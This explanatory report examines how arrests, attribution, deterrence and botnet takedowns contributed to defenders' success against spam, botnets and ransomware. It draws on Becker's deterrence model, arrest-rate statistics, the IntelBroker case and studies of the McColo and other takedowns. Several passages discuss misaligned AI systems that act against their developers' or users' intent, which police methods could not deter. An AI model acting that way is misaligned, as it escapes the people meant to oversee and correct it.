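# How much did arrests, attribution and deterrence contribute to defenders' success against spam, botnets and ransomware?

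## What does it mean to say that arrests helped defenders keep up?

Defenders have held spam, botnets and ransomware in check for about two decades without eliminating any of them. Engineers at software firms, mail providers and the organisations under attack build filters, fix software flaws and watch for intruders. Police and prosecutors arrest people, confiscate servers and money, and name suspects publicly, while governments add sanctions. How much of the credit belongs to engineers and how much to the authorities matters to a current dispute about artificial intelligence. Some writers take this record as a reason to expect that defenders who use AI will keep up with attackers who use it, and perhaps also with AI systems that attack without human direction.

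### The crimes and the arms race

In a security arms race, each side's improvements make the other side's current methods less useful, so both keep spending and neither wins for good. Spam, or unsolicited bulk email, is a good example. A spam filter blocks messages that resemble the junk in large collections of earlier mail. Spammers then change their wording until messages get through, and the filter's builders retrain it on the new examples. According to Brunton's *Spam* (2013), scientists and hackers took up this work between 2003 and 2010. Some of them tried to build filters from the internal email of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal.

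Spam is also a business. Spammers must pay for infrastructure before they can send anything, as the lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare security course points out, and they stop when spam is no longer profitable. Engineers and police can therefore both reduce spam by raising spammers' costs or cutting their income.

Much of the infrastructure consists of other people's computers. A botnet is a set of infected computers that one operator controls remotely, usually without the owners noticing. The operator sends orders from a machine called a command server, and the infected computers send spam, steal passwords or install more malicious software. They can also carry out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it fails. Websites called booters sell these attacks to customers, who need no technical skill.

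Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals demand payment for the key. Many groups copy the files first and run a leak site, where they list victims and publish the data of those who do not pay. Often a core group writes the software and handles payments, while affiliates break into victims' networks for a share of the ransom. Affiliates have to trust the core group to pay them, and victims have to believe that paying will get their files back.

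Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* includes one expert's account of what ransomware groups do when someone discovers an easy new way into a common product. In this account, they all scan the internet for vulnerable systems, attacks spike, and within a couple of weeks the groups run out of victims. Attacks then subside until the next flaw appears.

### The optimistic argument

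The argument from this record is that AI-assisted defenders will probably keep pace with AI attackers, because defenders adapted each time attackers improved over twenty years, and losses rose but stayed within what the economy could bear. AI now gives new tools to both sides, and on this argument defenders can use them at least as well as attackers can. The argument implicitly assumes that whatever restrained the old attackers will also restrain the new ones.

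Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, came close to this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They describe the essay as a statement of their worldview and do not set out the steps in this form. They see AI as a tool comparable to electricity or the internet, and argue that the main protection against its misuse must be at the places where an attack meets its target. For phishing, in which a fraudulent email tricks someone into giving up a password, they write that the most effective defences are mail filters, browser protection against malicious sites, operating-system security and user training, all of which "have evolved over decades to become effective against human attackers". They expect the same approach to work against AI-enabled attacks once defenders have strengthened it.

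They also think that AI often shifts the advantage to defenders, who can search their own systems for flaws and fix them first. Google, for instance, has added language models to its fuzzing tools, which feed a program many odd inputs until something breaks. They then go a large step further and argue that the same defences will help protect against misaligned AI, meaning a system that acts against the intent of its developer or user.

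Their list of what stops phishing does not include police work. Neither does the longer history they gave in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. That history covers internet worms, malicious programs that spread from machine to machine and caused billions of dollars in damage. They credit the recovery to payments for people who report flaws, better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and better patching. They write that fifteen-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the transition to AI. Their optimism depends on heavy investment in defence.

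Others give similar accounts of this history. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, credits Microsoft's decision to halt feature work on Windows and retrain 8,500 employees in secure design, as well as the security industry's layered defences. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, presents the models banks use to flag fraudulent payments and the tools email providers use to catch phishing as successes to imitate.

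The claim that losses stayed bounded is the least secure of the factual steps. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, makes it most directly, noting that computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor come to endanger a large share of the internet's economic output. That is compatible with steep growth in losses. Wilde and Landi (2024), in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime*, report record figures for 2023, with over a billion dollars in ransomware payments and $12.5 billion in cybercrime losses on the FBI's count. Worldwide estimates for 2025 run from $1.5 trillion to $10 trillion, according to the host of a Lawfare podcast, a range wide enough to fit almost any trend. A reader who commented on *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* argued that if attacks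 became easier, the damage would mostly take the form of valuable things that people never built. Loss figures would miss such damage, as when a clinic keeps its records offline out of fear.

Some specialists do not accept that defenders have kept up. Janow, Rattray and Venables, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that attackers have had fundamental advantages for decades, and scholars seem to lean the same way, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). Even if they are right, defenders have kept up in the modest sense that crime has not driven people off email or out of online commerce, and that is still worth explaining.

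Some also doubt the step about AI. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers because they can put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way, but it calls this "far from guaranteed". *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) is more pessimistic about most companies, which run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to adopt good practice.

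### The objection

These histories all credit engineering. But over the same years, police arrested botnet operators, seized servers and brought charges against ransomware groups, and anyone considering a career in cybercrime could read about it. Some of the success credited to filters and patches may therefore be due to the police.

The total harm from a type of crime is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss from each success. Filters and patches mainly lower the share that succeed. Arrests and threats mainly lower the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and 100 succeed, while fear of prison prevents another 1,000 attempts. An observer who sees only the 100 successes will think the technical defences are adequate. Without that fear, successes would double to 200 even though every filter worked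 as before.

No published version of this exact objection has turned up. The closest is the Golden Gate Institute's account of equilibrium, which lists fear of retaliation, including prosecution, among the mechanisms that limit attacks, alongside the risk of detection and diminishing returns. Its example is a ransomware gang that apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. This is weak evidence, since the gang may have worried about its reputation with future victims as much as about the police. But the institute's analysts also warn that AI could give advanced methods to people who care less about the consequences, which is close to the objection. If fear is part of what limits attacks, defences that look sufficient now may not be enough against attackers without that fear.

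A good objection is that the police may have contributed very little. Wilde and Landi, who interviewed dozens of current and former officials and other specialists, conclude that no criminal justice system has the global reach to deter or punish cross-border cybercrime. If they are right, technical defence deserves most of the credit it gets, and the optimistic argument is only slightly weaker. Yet they also value police operations against criminals' infrastructure, especially for small businesses, schools and hospitals that cannot afford proper security. For a school with no security staff, the weeks when a botnet is offline may be the best protection available. The police may well have contributed little to a large mail provider's defence but considerably to the school's.

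Narayanan and Kapoor could give a different reply, because they expect people to remain in control of AI. An AI-enabled attack would then normally have a human behind it, whom the police could pursue as they do now. If so, the objection only slightly weakens their argument about misuse. It is a bigger problem for their further claim about misaligned AI, a risk they call speculative, because the old defences would have to work against it with no criminal to arrest.

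Nobody can divide the credit into exact percentages, because police work and technical defence affect each other. Technology companies detect the threats that the police act on, and sometimes sue to disable criminal infrastructure themselves. Police who capture a botnet's servers can tell victims to clean their machines. Wilde and Landi ask whether frequent police operations might tempt organisations to neglect their own security, which would cancel some of the benefit.

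### Five ways in which police action can work

Only some police methods depend on a reachable person, meaning a human attacker whom some police force can both identify and arrest. Calling all police methods "arrests" hides that difference, which is the one that matters most for an attacker who cannot go to prison.

| Police action | How it reduces attacks | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a person | Someone in custody cannot attack | A reachable person |
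| Frightening others | People who might attack decide against it | People who believe that police could reach them |
| Naming someone | Travel, banking and partnerships become harder for the person named | An identified person or organisation, but no arrest |
| Taking machines or money | The attacker cannot operate until replacements are in place | Assets that a court, police force or company can get at, but no person |
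| Destroying trust | Criminals stop working with or paying one another | Several attackers who depend on one another, but no arrest |

Before the police can arrest anyone, they need attribution, which means establishing who is behind an attack. An investigator may trace an attack to a machine, then to an online persona, then to a named person or an organisation, but only a named person can go to prison. Cybercriminals work through technical and financial intermediaries to make themselves harder to trace. Even a successful trace may lead to a safe haven, a country that does not arrest or extradite attackers who strike abroad. *Western Law Enforcement Agencies are Going on the Cyber Offensive*, a commentary by Wilde and Landi for the British defence institute RUSI, mentions Russia as a permissive environment. Between countries that have legal assistance treaties, the paperwork can still take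 months or years.

Deterrence prevents attacks by making potential attackers fear the consequences. It is specific when they have been punished before, and general when the punishment fell on others. Incapacitation prevents attacks by locking attackers up or taking away their means, so it works whatever they believe. Deterrence works only on people who think punishment is likely and bad enough to matter, and an attacker in a safe haven can discount the threat of punishment almost entirely.

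Publicly naming a suspect works partly because he could be arrested. An indictment makes foreign travel dangerous for him only because some country on the route would detain him. Other effects don't depend on arrest. Banks that obey sanctions law will refuse a sanctioned person's business, and associates may avoid him. Publishing only a nickname achieves much less, since its owner can drop it.

The authorities can take attackers' machines or money without having a suspect. A takedown is an operation that cuts off, takes over or confiscates the servers or domain names that attackers depend on, with or without arrests. It is also a seizure if the authorities confiscate the servers, domain names or money. Wilde and Landi explain that in a typical botnet case, officers take control of the domain names through which infected computers check for commands, then redirect the traffic to a police machine.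 They can measure the botnet, notify victims and sometimes send the infected computers software that cripples the botnet. American investigators gained much broader legal authority to do this in 2016, when a change to the federal rules of criminal procedure let one warrant cover devices in many districts.

Police can also use a confiscated server to identify the people who use it. In 2015 the FBI took over a child-abuse website, ran it for two weeks and planted software on the devices of more than 1,300 visitors. It identified suspects around the world and arrested several in the United States, though some later contested the warrant in court.

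Trust is a weak point for criminals because they cannot sue a partner who cheats them and must rely on reputation. Once police have been inside a group's systems, every affiliate has reason to wonder what the police now know. Wilde and Landi list damaged reputations and distrust within the ranks among the aims of takedowns, but they call the rationale "notional" and note that there is no standard measure of whether these operations work. A group can also respond by closing and reopening under another name, although it then has to earn its standing with affiliates again.

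Any of the five can displace crime to another group, place or method, which is why sceptics call takedowns a game of whack-a-mole. Wilde and Landi answer that the downtime spares victims even when the criminals rebuild, so a temporary effect still has value. That effect is hard to measure because the police often combine several methods in one operation, such as confiscating servers and announcing names on the same day. A drop in attacks the following month could come from either, and if the same people have reopened elsewhere, the drop may appear only in the statistics for the old name.

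## How can arresting, naming or threatening people reduce attacks?

A threat of punishment reduces attacks only if it changes somebody's decision to attack. The usual model of that decision comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which assumes that a person commits an offence when he expects to do better from it than from other uses of his time. In this model, criminals have much the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose from crime.

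### The attacker's calculation

Let Y stand for the gain from an offence, p for the probability of conviction, and f for the punishment, expressed as an amount of money. An offender who escapes keeps Y, and one whom a court convicts ends up with Y − f. Becker weights the two outcomes by their probabilities to get the expected utility, or average satisfaction, of the offence:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

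If the offender is indifferent to risk, he cares only about the average amount of money, and the formula simplifies to Y − p × f. An attack is then worthwhile when the gain (Y) exceeds the probability of punishment (p) times its cost (f).

Suppose, with invented figures, that an intruder can gain $20,000 from an attack and that a conviction would cost him the equivalent of $2 million in fines, lost earnings and lost freedom. He breaks even if the chance of conviction is 1%, because 1% of $2 million is $20,000. Above 1%, a calculating attacker stays away. At 0.3%, the expected cost is only $6,000, so he comes out $14,000 ahead on average. A conviction would then have to cost him more than about $6.7 million to deter him. If a conviction still cost him $2 million but he could earn $5,000 legally in the same time, any chance of conviction above 0.75% would deter him.

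The model multiplies the probability of being caught (p) by the resulting loss (f), so the threat of punishment has no effect when either is zero. Even a fifty-year sentence won't deter an attacker who is sure he won't be caught, which is roughly the position of one in a safe haven, and certain detection won't deter someone who would lose nothing by it. Only the size of the gain, the attacker's own expenses and the appeal of other work then affect his decision. Filters and patches reduce the gain and raise the expenses, so they keep working when the threat of punishment does not.

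### Certainty, severity and belief

Judges and police officers have long believed that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. In the simple version of the model the two should matter equally, since doubling either one doubles the expected penalty, p × f. Becker concluded that if the judges and police are right, offenders must enjoy risk. Losing a second million dollars hurts a person who enjoys risk less than losing the first, so doubling the penalty less than doubles the expected pain, while doubling the chance of conviction exactly doubles it.

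In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin points out that an arrest alone can make someone lose his job, his standing and his family's good opinion, whatever the court later decides. He also breaks the probability of punishment into a product of several probabilities: that the police catch the offender, that prosecutors then charge him, that a court convicts him and that it imposes a penalty. Nearly all the evidence that certainty deters concerns the first of these, so he concludes that the certainty of being caught is what deters.

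The evidence that harsher punishment deters crime is much weaker. In Florida, penalties rise sharply when young offenders turn 18 and move to the adult courts, but researchers found no clear drop in offending at that age. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's law on third offences did appear to deter crime, since people with two qualifying convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with one, but the long sentences probably cost more than the prevented crimes were worth. By contrast, a randomised trial found that the near-certain prospect of even a short time in jail strongly encouraged people to pay overdue fines.

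It is unclear how much of this applies to hackers, because the best evidence concerns visible police. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply, but fraud changed less. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being present, and he finds little strong evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. Online fraud and intrusion look more like the Danish fraud than the robberies. Ransomware affiliates don't see police patrols, so police have to rely mostly on catching them afterwards, which has weaker evidence of deterring others.

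Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe the risks are, because they don't know the true odds. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reports that people's estimates of risk often, but not always, affect how much they break rules. He ranks likelihood of punishment first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is more doubtful about speed, which researchers have seldom measured. Its effect is unclear even in theory, since a person might sensibly want to get a prison term over with. A change in belief may also be too small to matter. In one American survey, young men's perceived chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

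If deterrence depends on what attackers believe, the police may benefit from seeming to know more than they do. Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues interviewed 13 police officers, prosecutors and security specialists for *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, and one officer argued that uncertainty about what the police know deters attackers. Six of the 13 thought that arrests had a significant impact, four said it depended on the arrested person's role, and three saw no effect or could not tell. These are opinions rather than measurements, and police officers might have had reason to rate arrests more highly.

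In the model, public naming is a penalty that doesn't require a conviction. Germany's federal police, the BKA, name suspects partly to destroy their reputations among other criminals, according to heise online's *BKA cybercrime situation*. The probability of this penalty is the chance of being identified, which is higher than the chance of being convicted, but the penalty is probably much milder than a prison term.

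### What a prison term prevents

A prison term prevents the attacks the prisoner would have carried out during it, minus those that other criminals carry out in his place. Suppose, with invented figures, that he would have carried out 40 attacks a year and goes to prison for three years. If nobody replaces him, his imprisonment prevents 120 attacks. If other criminals make up 75% of the missing attacks, it prevents 30.

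Estimates of how much ordinary crime is prevented by imprisoning someone for a year have fallen a long way. Bushway's *Incapacitation* describes early studies that asked prisoners about their past offending and estimated almost 200 serious crimes prevented per prisoner per year. That figure was too high because a few prisoners who reported enormous numbers pulled up the average, and because prisoners were describing the most active period of their offending. Later studies estimated 15 to 20, and the best modern estimates are two to five. But a Dutch policy aimed at habitual offenders, who had 31 previous convictions on average, prevented more than 50 reported crimes per prison year. A year in prison prevents the most crime when a country jails few people and picks the most active offenders. Prison may therefore be well suited to cybercrime, where one skilled intruder can attack a great many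 victims and few such intruders are in prison.

It is uncertain how often other offenders replace those who are arrested. Bushway considers replacement most plausible in drug dealing, where another dealer can take over the corner, and says it is hard to measure. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by counting all the crime in a place instead of one person's crimes, but this helps little when an attacker lives in one country and the victims live in many others.

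The effect of an arrest must depend largely on whom the police catch. A money launderer or an affiliate who rents ransomware may be easy to replace, and one specialist whom Meurs and colleagues interviewed said that if police catch only minor figures, "the big ones will just keep going". Arresting an administrator can also prevent other people's attacks, because they depend on him. For example, if ten affiliates each make 40 attacks a year and his arrest leaves them without working software for two months, it prevents about 67 of their attacks, in addition to any he would have made himself.

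Defenders can't count on prison to make people less likely to reoffend after release. Nagin reads the research as showing that imprisonment has no effect on later offending, or slightly increases it, compared with penalties such as probation. Results in the studies Bushway reviews vary by country, with jail raising later offending in Harris County, Texas, and lowering it in Norway.

### From a machine to a named person

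None of this happens unless investigators can identify who is behind an attack, and at first they usually know only which machine it came from. The victim's records show the network address the intruder connected from. Investigators ask the company that runs that machine who was using it, with a court order if the law requires one. Often the machine belongs to another victim, or the attacker has rented it under a false name, and its records lead only to another such machine.

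Investigators therefore also try to identify an attacker from the nickname he uses to sell, recruit and boast online. His reputation is tied to the nickname, so he has a reason to keep it, and the longer he uses it, the more chances he has to make a mistake. He might register on a forum with an old email address or once forget to switch on the software that hides his location. If police later seize the forum's server, its database may show every member's sign-up address, login times and private messages, including those of people who became careful only after their first month.

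Investigators can also identify attackers through payments. Bitcoin transactions are recorded on a public ledger, so investigators can follow money from one wallet to another until it reaches a company that checks its customers' identities. An arrested accomplice can describe things that aren't in any log, and an undercover officer can tempt the attacker into a mistake.

The case of IntelBroker, a persona on the criminal marketplace BreachForums, combined several of these methods. In the US Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Kai West*, an FBI agent accuses Kai West of being IntelBroker and of conspiring from December 2022 to February 2025 to break into computers. A complaint is an accusation, not a court's finding.

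IntelBroker mostly took payment in Monero, a cryptocurrency that conceals who paid whom. On 26 January 2023, an undercover officer offered him $250 in Bitcoin for stolen data and he accepted, according to The Block's *FBI's undercover $250 Bitcoin payment helps take down alleged serial corporate hacker*. DL News reports that the wallet he gave for the payment had received money from a second wallet, which had been funded from an account at Ramp, a service that exchanges ordinary currency for cryptocurrency. Ramp checks identities, and someone had opened the account with West's British driving licence. The same licence was on an account at the exchange Coinbase under the name Kyle Northern.

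That established who had opened the accounts, but not who typed IntelBroker's messages. The remaining link, according to Lyons, a reporter for The Register, was that both accounts used West's personal email address, whose user had watched YouTube videos that IntelBroker then posted on the forum. West was also at risk from his alleged partners. The US Department of Justice's *Serial hacker IntelBroker charged* counts 158 public messages offering stolen data, at least 46 of which point to work with one forum member, who could have become a witness.

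If he had insisted on Monero that day, the payment would probably have given investigators no lead, although they might have found another. The result was also slow, since the complaint alleges two more years of hacking after the $250 sale.

The chain can break at almost any step. A careful attacker may never connect his persona to his own email, or may pay somebody else to turn the money into cash. A hosting company abroad may ignore the request for records, or answer after it has deleted them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* credits much of the success in identifying attackers to signs that people leave in their work, such as reused malicious software and habits in the design of attacks. These signs can link many attacks to one group, but they do not give a court a name to put on a warrant. Police may also be unable to arrest a named suspect who is in a safe haven.

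### How likely is an arrest?

The best-known estimate is that arrests amounted to 0.31% of the cybercrime incidents that victims reported to the FBI in 2016. It comes from *To Catch a Hacker*, by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, which the Washington think tank Third Way published in 2018. They wanted the government to put more effort into catching hackers, so a low figure suited their case, but they explained their method and admitted that the data were poor.

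The estimate counted 581 arrests for hacking by state and local police and 251 arrests by the Secret Service. The FBI had stopped publishing its own figure, so the estimate assumed that it was similar to those of the two previous years, 49 and 105. The stated total was 871 to 927, but the parts add up to 881 to 937, which hardly changes the result. Dividing the total by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's internet crime centre received that year gives a rate of about 0.3%. Assuming that only one victim in six reports the crime lowers the rate to about 0.05%.

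The arrests and the complaints do not match well. Most of the arrests were for hacking, while the complaints also covered many kinds of online fraud. Local police may have made some arrests in cases that nobody reported to the FBI's centre, and only some local forces supplied figures. The table divides the 927 arrests by four totals, all drawn from numbers in the study, and applies the invented $2 million penalty to each result.

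| Incidents counted | Number | Arrests per incident | Expected cost of one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints of data breaches, ransomware and other malicious software | 33,029 | 2.8% | about $56,000 |
| Complaints that Eoyang and colleagues thought could be serious breaches or attempts | 193,700 | 0.48% | about $9,600 |
| All complaints | 298,728 | 0.31% | about $6,200 |
| All complaints, if one victim in six reports | about 1.8 million | 0.05% | about $1,000 |

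A calculating attacker who stood to gain $20,000 would be deterred if the first row's estimate were right, but not if any of the others were, so the answer depends on the choice of denominator. The first row's estimate is probably too high because it leaves out the many victims who never complained, but nobody knows by how much.

Later figures from the United States mostly repeat this one. Dixon (2019), in *Fighting cybercrime*, a World Economic Forum article, restated it as the chance of successful investigation and prosecution, a stricter measure than arrest. In Vumetric's *If only 3 in 100,000 cyber-crimes are prosecuted, why not train cops* (2020), Eoyang suggested the true ratio might be three in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the official three in 1,000, because the FBI tends to underestimate the amount of cybercrime. Third Way's *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime* still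 gave "less than 1%", again with the caveat that the data were incomplete.

German statistics look far more encouraging, but German police count a case as cleared once they know the legal identity of at least one suspect, whether or not anyone arrests him. BKA's *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime* for 2025 gives a clearance rate of 31.4% for 126,034 domestic cases and 2.0% for 207,888 cases in which the offender was abroad or in an unknown place, or about 13% overall. The split exaggerates the contrast between the two groups, because counting cases with no known location as foreign leaves the domestic group with more of the cases in which investigators already had some information.

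Counting unreported crime would lower the German rates too. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, found that only a quarter of victims in its consumer survey went to the police. If that held for all the recorded offences, the 13% would fall to about 3%. In the state of Saxony, the share of cases cleared fell from 54.8% in 2021 to 35.7% in 2025, according to Landeskriminalamt Sachsen's *Cybercrime*, mainly because recorded cases grew by a third while the number cleared fell slightly.

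Eoyang and colleagues compare their arrest rate with US clearance rates of 18% for property crime and 46% for violent crime. That comparison is too harsh on the cyber police, because a clearance rate counts solved cases, and one burglar's arrest may solve a dozen, whereas Eoyang and colleagues counted people arrested. If police arrest one botnet operator who has robbed 5,000 victims, the arrest rate for those crimes is 0.02%, even though the police have solved all of them.

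Small risks also add up for someone who attacks often. If each attack carries an independent 0.3% chance of arrest, an intruder who makes 40 a year has an 11% chance of arrest within one year and a 30% chance within three. Each attack may still be profitable on average, so the threat of arrest does not deter him, but an actual arrest may eventually stop him.

Even if every crime were reported and every arrest counted, the arrest rate would not show how many people the threat of arrest had stopped. Nagin makes this point about ordinary crime. Arrests per crime measure the risk only in the crimes people committed, and leave out those they gave up because the risk looked too high. Suppose a tenth of potential attackers live where police would catch them after 3% of their attacks, and the rest live where nobody would catch them. The first group would face an expected cost of $60,000 per attack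 for a gain of $20,000, so they never attack. Every recorded attack then comes from the second group, and the arrest rate is zero, although the threat has stopped everyone who could have been caught.

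## Did botnet takedowns and arrests cause the fall in spam?

Researchers can track what happens to a crime after someone acts against it, instead of counting arrests. This is easier for spam than for most cybercrime because anyone who runs a mail server can count it. Spam grew quickly after 2005, then fell from mid-2010 until at least 2014, with interruptions. Over the same years, companies and police forces shut down one botnet after another. The most thorough study of the period suggests that the takedowns deserve little of the credit for the fall. Of the twelve events it covers, six cut spam in the first week and only three had reduced it after six weeks. The study has almost no evidence on arrests, and it cannot show whether fear of arrest kept anyone out of the spam business.

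### Counting the machines that send spam

*Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 127 billion messages that arrived over ten years at a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody has ever published or used. Any message sent there is almost certainly spam. The messages came from 440 million internet addresses, which the researchers traced to 260 internet providers in 60 countries.

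They counted the machines that sent spam and compared the total with the number of customers. For each provider and each week, they divided the average daily number of spam-sending addresses (A) by the number of customers (C):

W = A / C

If 2,000 addresses at a provider with a million customers send spam, W is 0.2%. Dividing by customers makes large and small providers comparable and keeps growth in the number of people online from looking like growth in spam. The worldwide figure ranged from 0.00091% to 0.33%. Counting messages per customer instead gave essentially the same results.

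A simple comparison of spam before and after a takedown would be unreliable, because the figures for single providers sometimes jump wildly. In April 2011, the rate at one Pakistani provider rose more than 800-fold in a week. The researchers therefore used an autoregressive model, which predicts this week's level mainly from last week's:

ln W(this week) = β₀ × ln W(last week) + other factors + error

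ln is the natural logarithm, and the other factors include national income per head, spam levels at nearby providers and the provider's position in the network. The estimates of β₀ lie between 0.976 and 0.994, so most providers change little from one week to the next. The model accounts for 98% of the variation, mostly because of last week's level, and for 58% without that term.

To measure a takedown's effect, the researchers added a variable for each week from the takedown until six weeks later. Each variable equals 1 in its own week and 0 in all others, and its coefficient measures how far spam that week departed from what the model would otherwise predict. Because the model uses logarithms, the weekly coefficients can be added together, and raising e to the power of their sum and subtracting 1 gives the percentage change.

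In the first week after the closure of McColo, a hosting company, spam fell by 17.4% (a coefficient of about −0.19). Six weeks later, it was 44.6% higher than before the closure (coefficients summing to about 0.37). The coefficients for the later weeks must therefore add up to about 0.56, so spam rose by roughly 75% from its low point. The researchers treated statistically insignificant coefficients as zero and found no significant changes after the sixth week.

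Such a coefficient reflects anything unusual that happened in a given week, whether or not the takedown caused it. If another gang starts a big campaign three weeks after a takedown, its spam makes the takedown look less effective. There was also no group of providers unaffected by the takedowns to use as a comparison.

The findings also depend on data from one spam trap, which Edwards and colleagues concede may reflect only a few unsophisticated gangs. They compared this data with data from Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers. The two sources showed broadly the same trend from 2010 until mid-2012, when Spamhaus recorded a brief rise and the trap recorded a continued fall.

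### Twelve events

The table shows the estimated change in spam-sending addresses per customer worldwide. The researchers could not separate the effects of two events whose six-week periods overlapped.

| Target | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bredolab, October 2010 (overlaps with SpamIt) | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, March 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
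| Waledac, March 2010 | Cutting off command servers | Not significant | −3.5% |
| McColo, November 2008 | Cutting off command servers | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Coreflood, April 2011 (overlaps with Rustock) | Cutting off command servers | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos, September 2011 | Cutting off command servers | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos variant, April 2012 | Cutting off command servers | Not significant | +30.1% |
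| Grum, July 2012 (overlaps with Hermes-Carberp) | Cutting off command servers | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, January 2013 | Cutting off command servers | −21.7% | +113.8% |
| Mariposa, December 2009 | Taking control of command servers | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Hermes-Carberp, June 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| SpamIt, October 2010 | Closure by its owners | Not significant | +6.1% |

Only the Bredolab and Rustock takedowns were followed by a large fall in spam that lasted six weeks, and in both cases the authorities physically confiscated servers. Spam rose after six of the seven operations that only cut a botnet's communications. Seizures may work better, but these two came less than five months apart, when spam was already falling, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the timing. Edwards and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion from the pattern, and two cases would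 be weak evidence for one anyway.

There is even less evidence on arrests. Only one case, Hermes-Carberp, involved an arrest alone, when Russian authorities arrested a suspect. Spam then rose, but the arrest coincided with a worldwide spike in the data in mid-2012, so the rise does not show that arrests increase spam. The other arrest, in the Bredolab case, was accompanied by a seizure and came a month after a large spam business had closed.

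Some of the rises may be displacement. Edwards and colleagues suggest that spammers who lose machines in one region may look for vulnerable ones elsewhere. After the Bredolab operation, the Czech rate nearly doubled within six weeks, although the world rate fell. After Grum, the rate fell in South America and rose in the rest of the world. The attackers behind Mariposa regained control of the botnet and used it to attack internet providers.

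Displacement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Spam more than doubled after the Virut takedown, and it is hard to see how losing one botnet could cause that. Something unrelated probably contributed to the rise in early 2013, and if so, unrelated events may also have distorted the smaller changes, including the falls.

### McColo: two network companies and a newspaper

McColo was a Californian company that rented out servers, and its customers included the operators of six major botnets. Complaints about it had achieved nothing. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that the Washington Post then showed the results of an investigation to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both withdrew their services, and McColo went offline on 11 November 2008. The paper describes no police involvement.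 Infected computers all over the world immediately lost contact with their command servers, and according to early reports, spam fell to as little as a third of its previous level.

How long spam stayed low after the McColo shutdown depended on where it was measured. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) uses mail logs from several sites, including a company in Tokyo and a site on a scientific research network. Spam fell by 40% to 50% at both. By April 2009 it had almost returned to its old level at the research site, but at the company it was still lower in early May, six months after the shutdown. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) uses a security vendor's data, which showed that spam fell in 87% of the regions that sent it but that its volume later recovered fully.

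These results show that a single trap can be misleading. In the months before the closure, Srizbi, the largest botnet that McColo hosted, sent 30% to 45% of the Tokyo company's spam but only 11% to 15% of the University of Wisconsin's. A trap that happened to be on few of Srizbi's mailing lists would have recorded a small fall and a quick recovery. This may partly explain the worldwide rise of 44.6% after six weeks.

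Srizbi never fully recovered. It reappeared about two weeks later in a new version, which spread less widely and sent between 2% and 8% of the Tokyo company's spam in early 2009. Mori and colleagues think an update to Microsoft's tool for removing malicious software may have helped to hold it back. Spammers moved to other botnets. One of them, Xarvester, appeared shortly after Srizbi went offline and had very similar traits, according to *Harvesting Data on the Xarvester Botmaster* (2012), an article on the journalist Brian Krebs's website, KrebsOnSecurity. The closure largely destroyed one botnet, but the spammers and their customers were still free to do business.

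The kind of spam that disappeared also matters, because some spam was already easy to block. Clayton studied seven weeks of incoming mail at a British provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider could reject some spam without examining its content, for example when the sender was on a blacklist or the recipient did not exist. For some customers, it had been rejecting up to 900,000 messages a day to non-existent addresses, and after the closure it rejected about 50,000. Blacklisted mail also fell by more than spam as a whole.

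A good part of the lost spam was therefore mail that crude defences were already stopping. The effect was limited: before the closure, the provider rejected between 32% and 56% of all spam without checking its content, depending on the day, and afterwards it rejected a steady 43% or so. Still, the two-thirds fall in spam overstates how much the closure helped people reading their email. Mail providers benefited from having less traffic to process, but many of the missing messages would never have reached an inbox.

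### SpamIt: did a Russian investigation close it?

SpamIt, a Russian business that paid spammers to send customers to online pharmacies, announced its closure in September 2010 and stopped operating at the end of the month. Its owners shut it down themselves, so this was not a takedown, although Edwards and colleagues included it among their twelve events. CircleID's *Global spam levels drop following certain events* (2010) reproduces a New York Times report that spam fell by about a fifth, or 50 billion messages a day, and that the network company Cisco attributed the fall to the closure.

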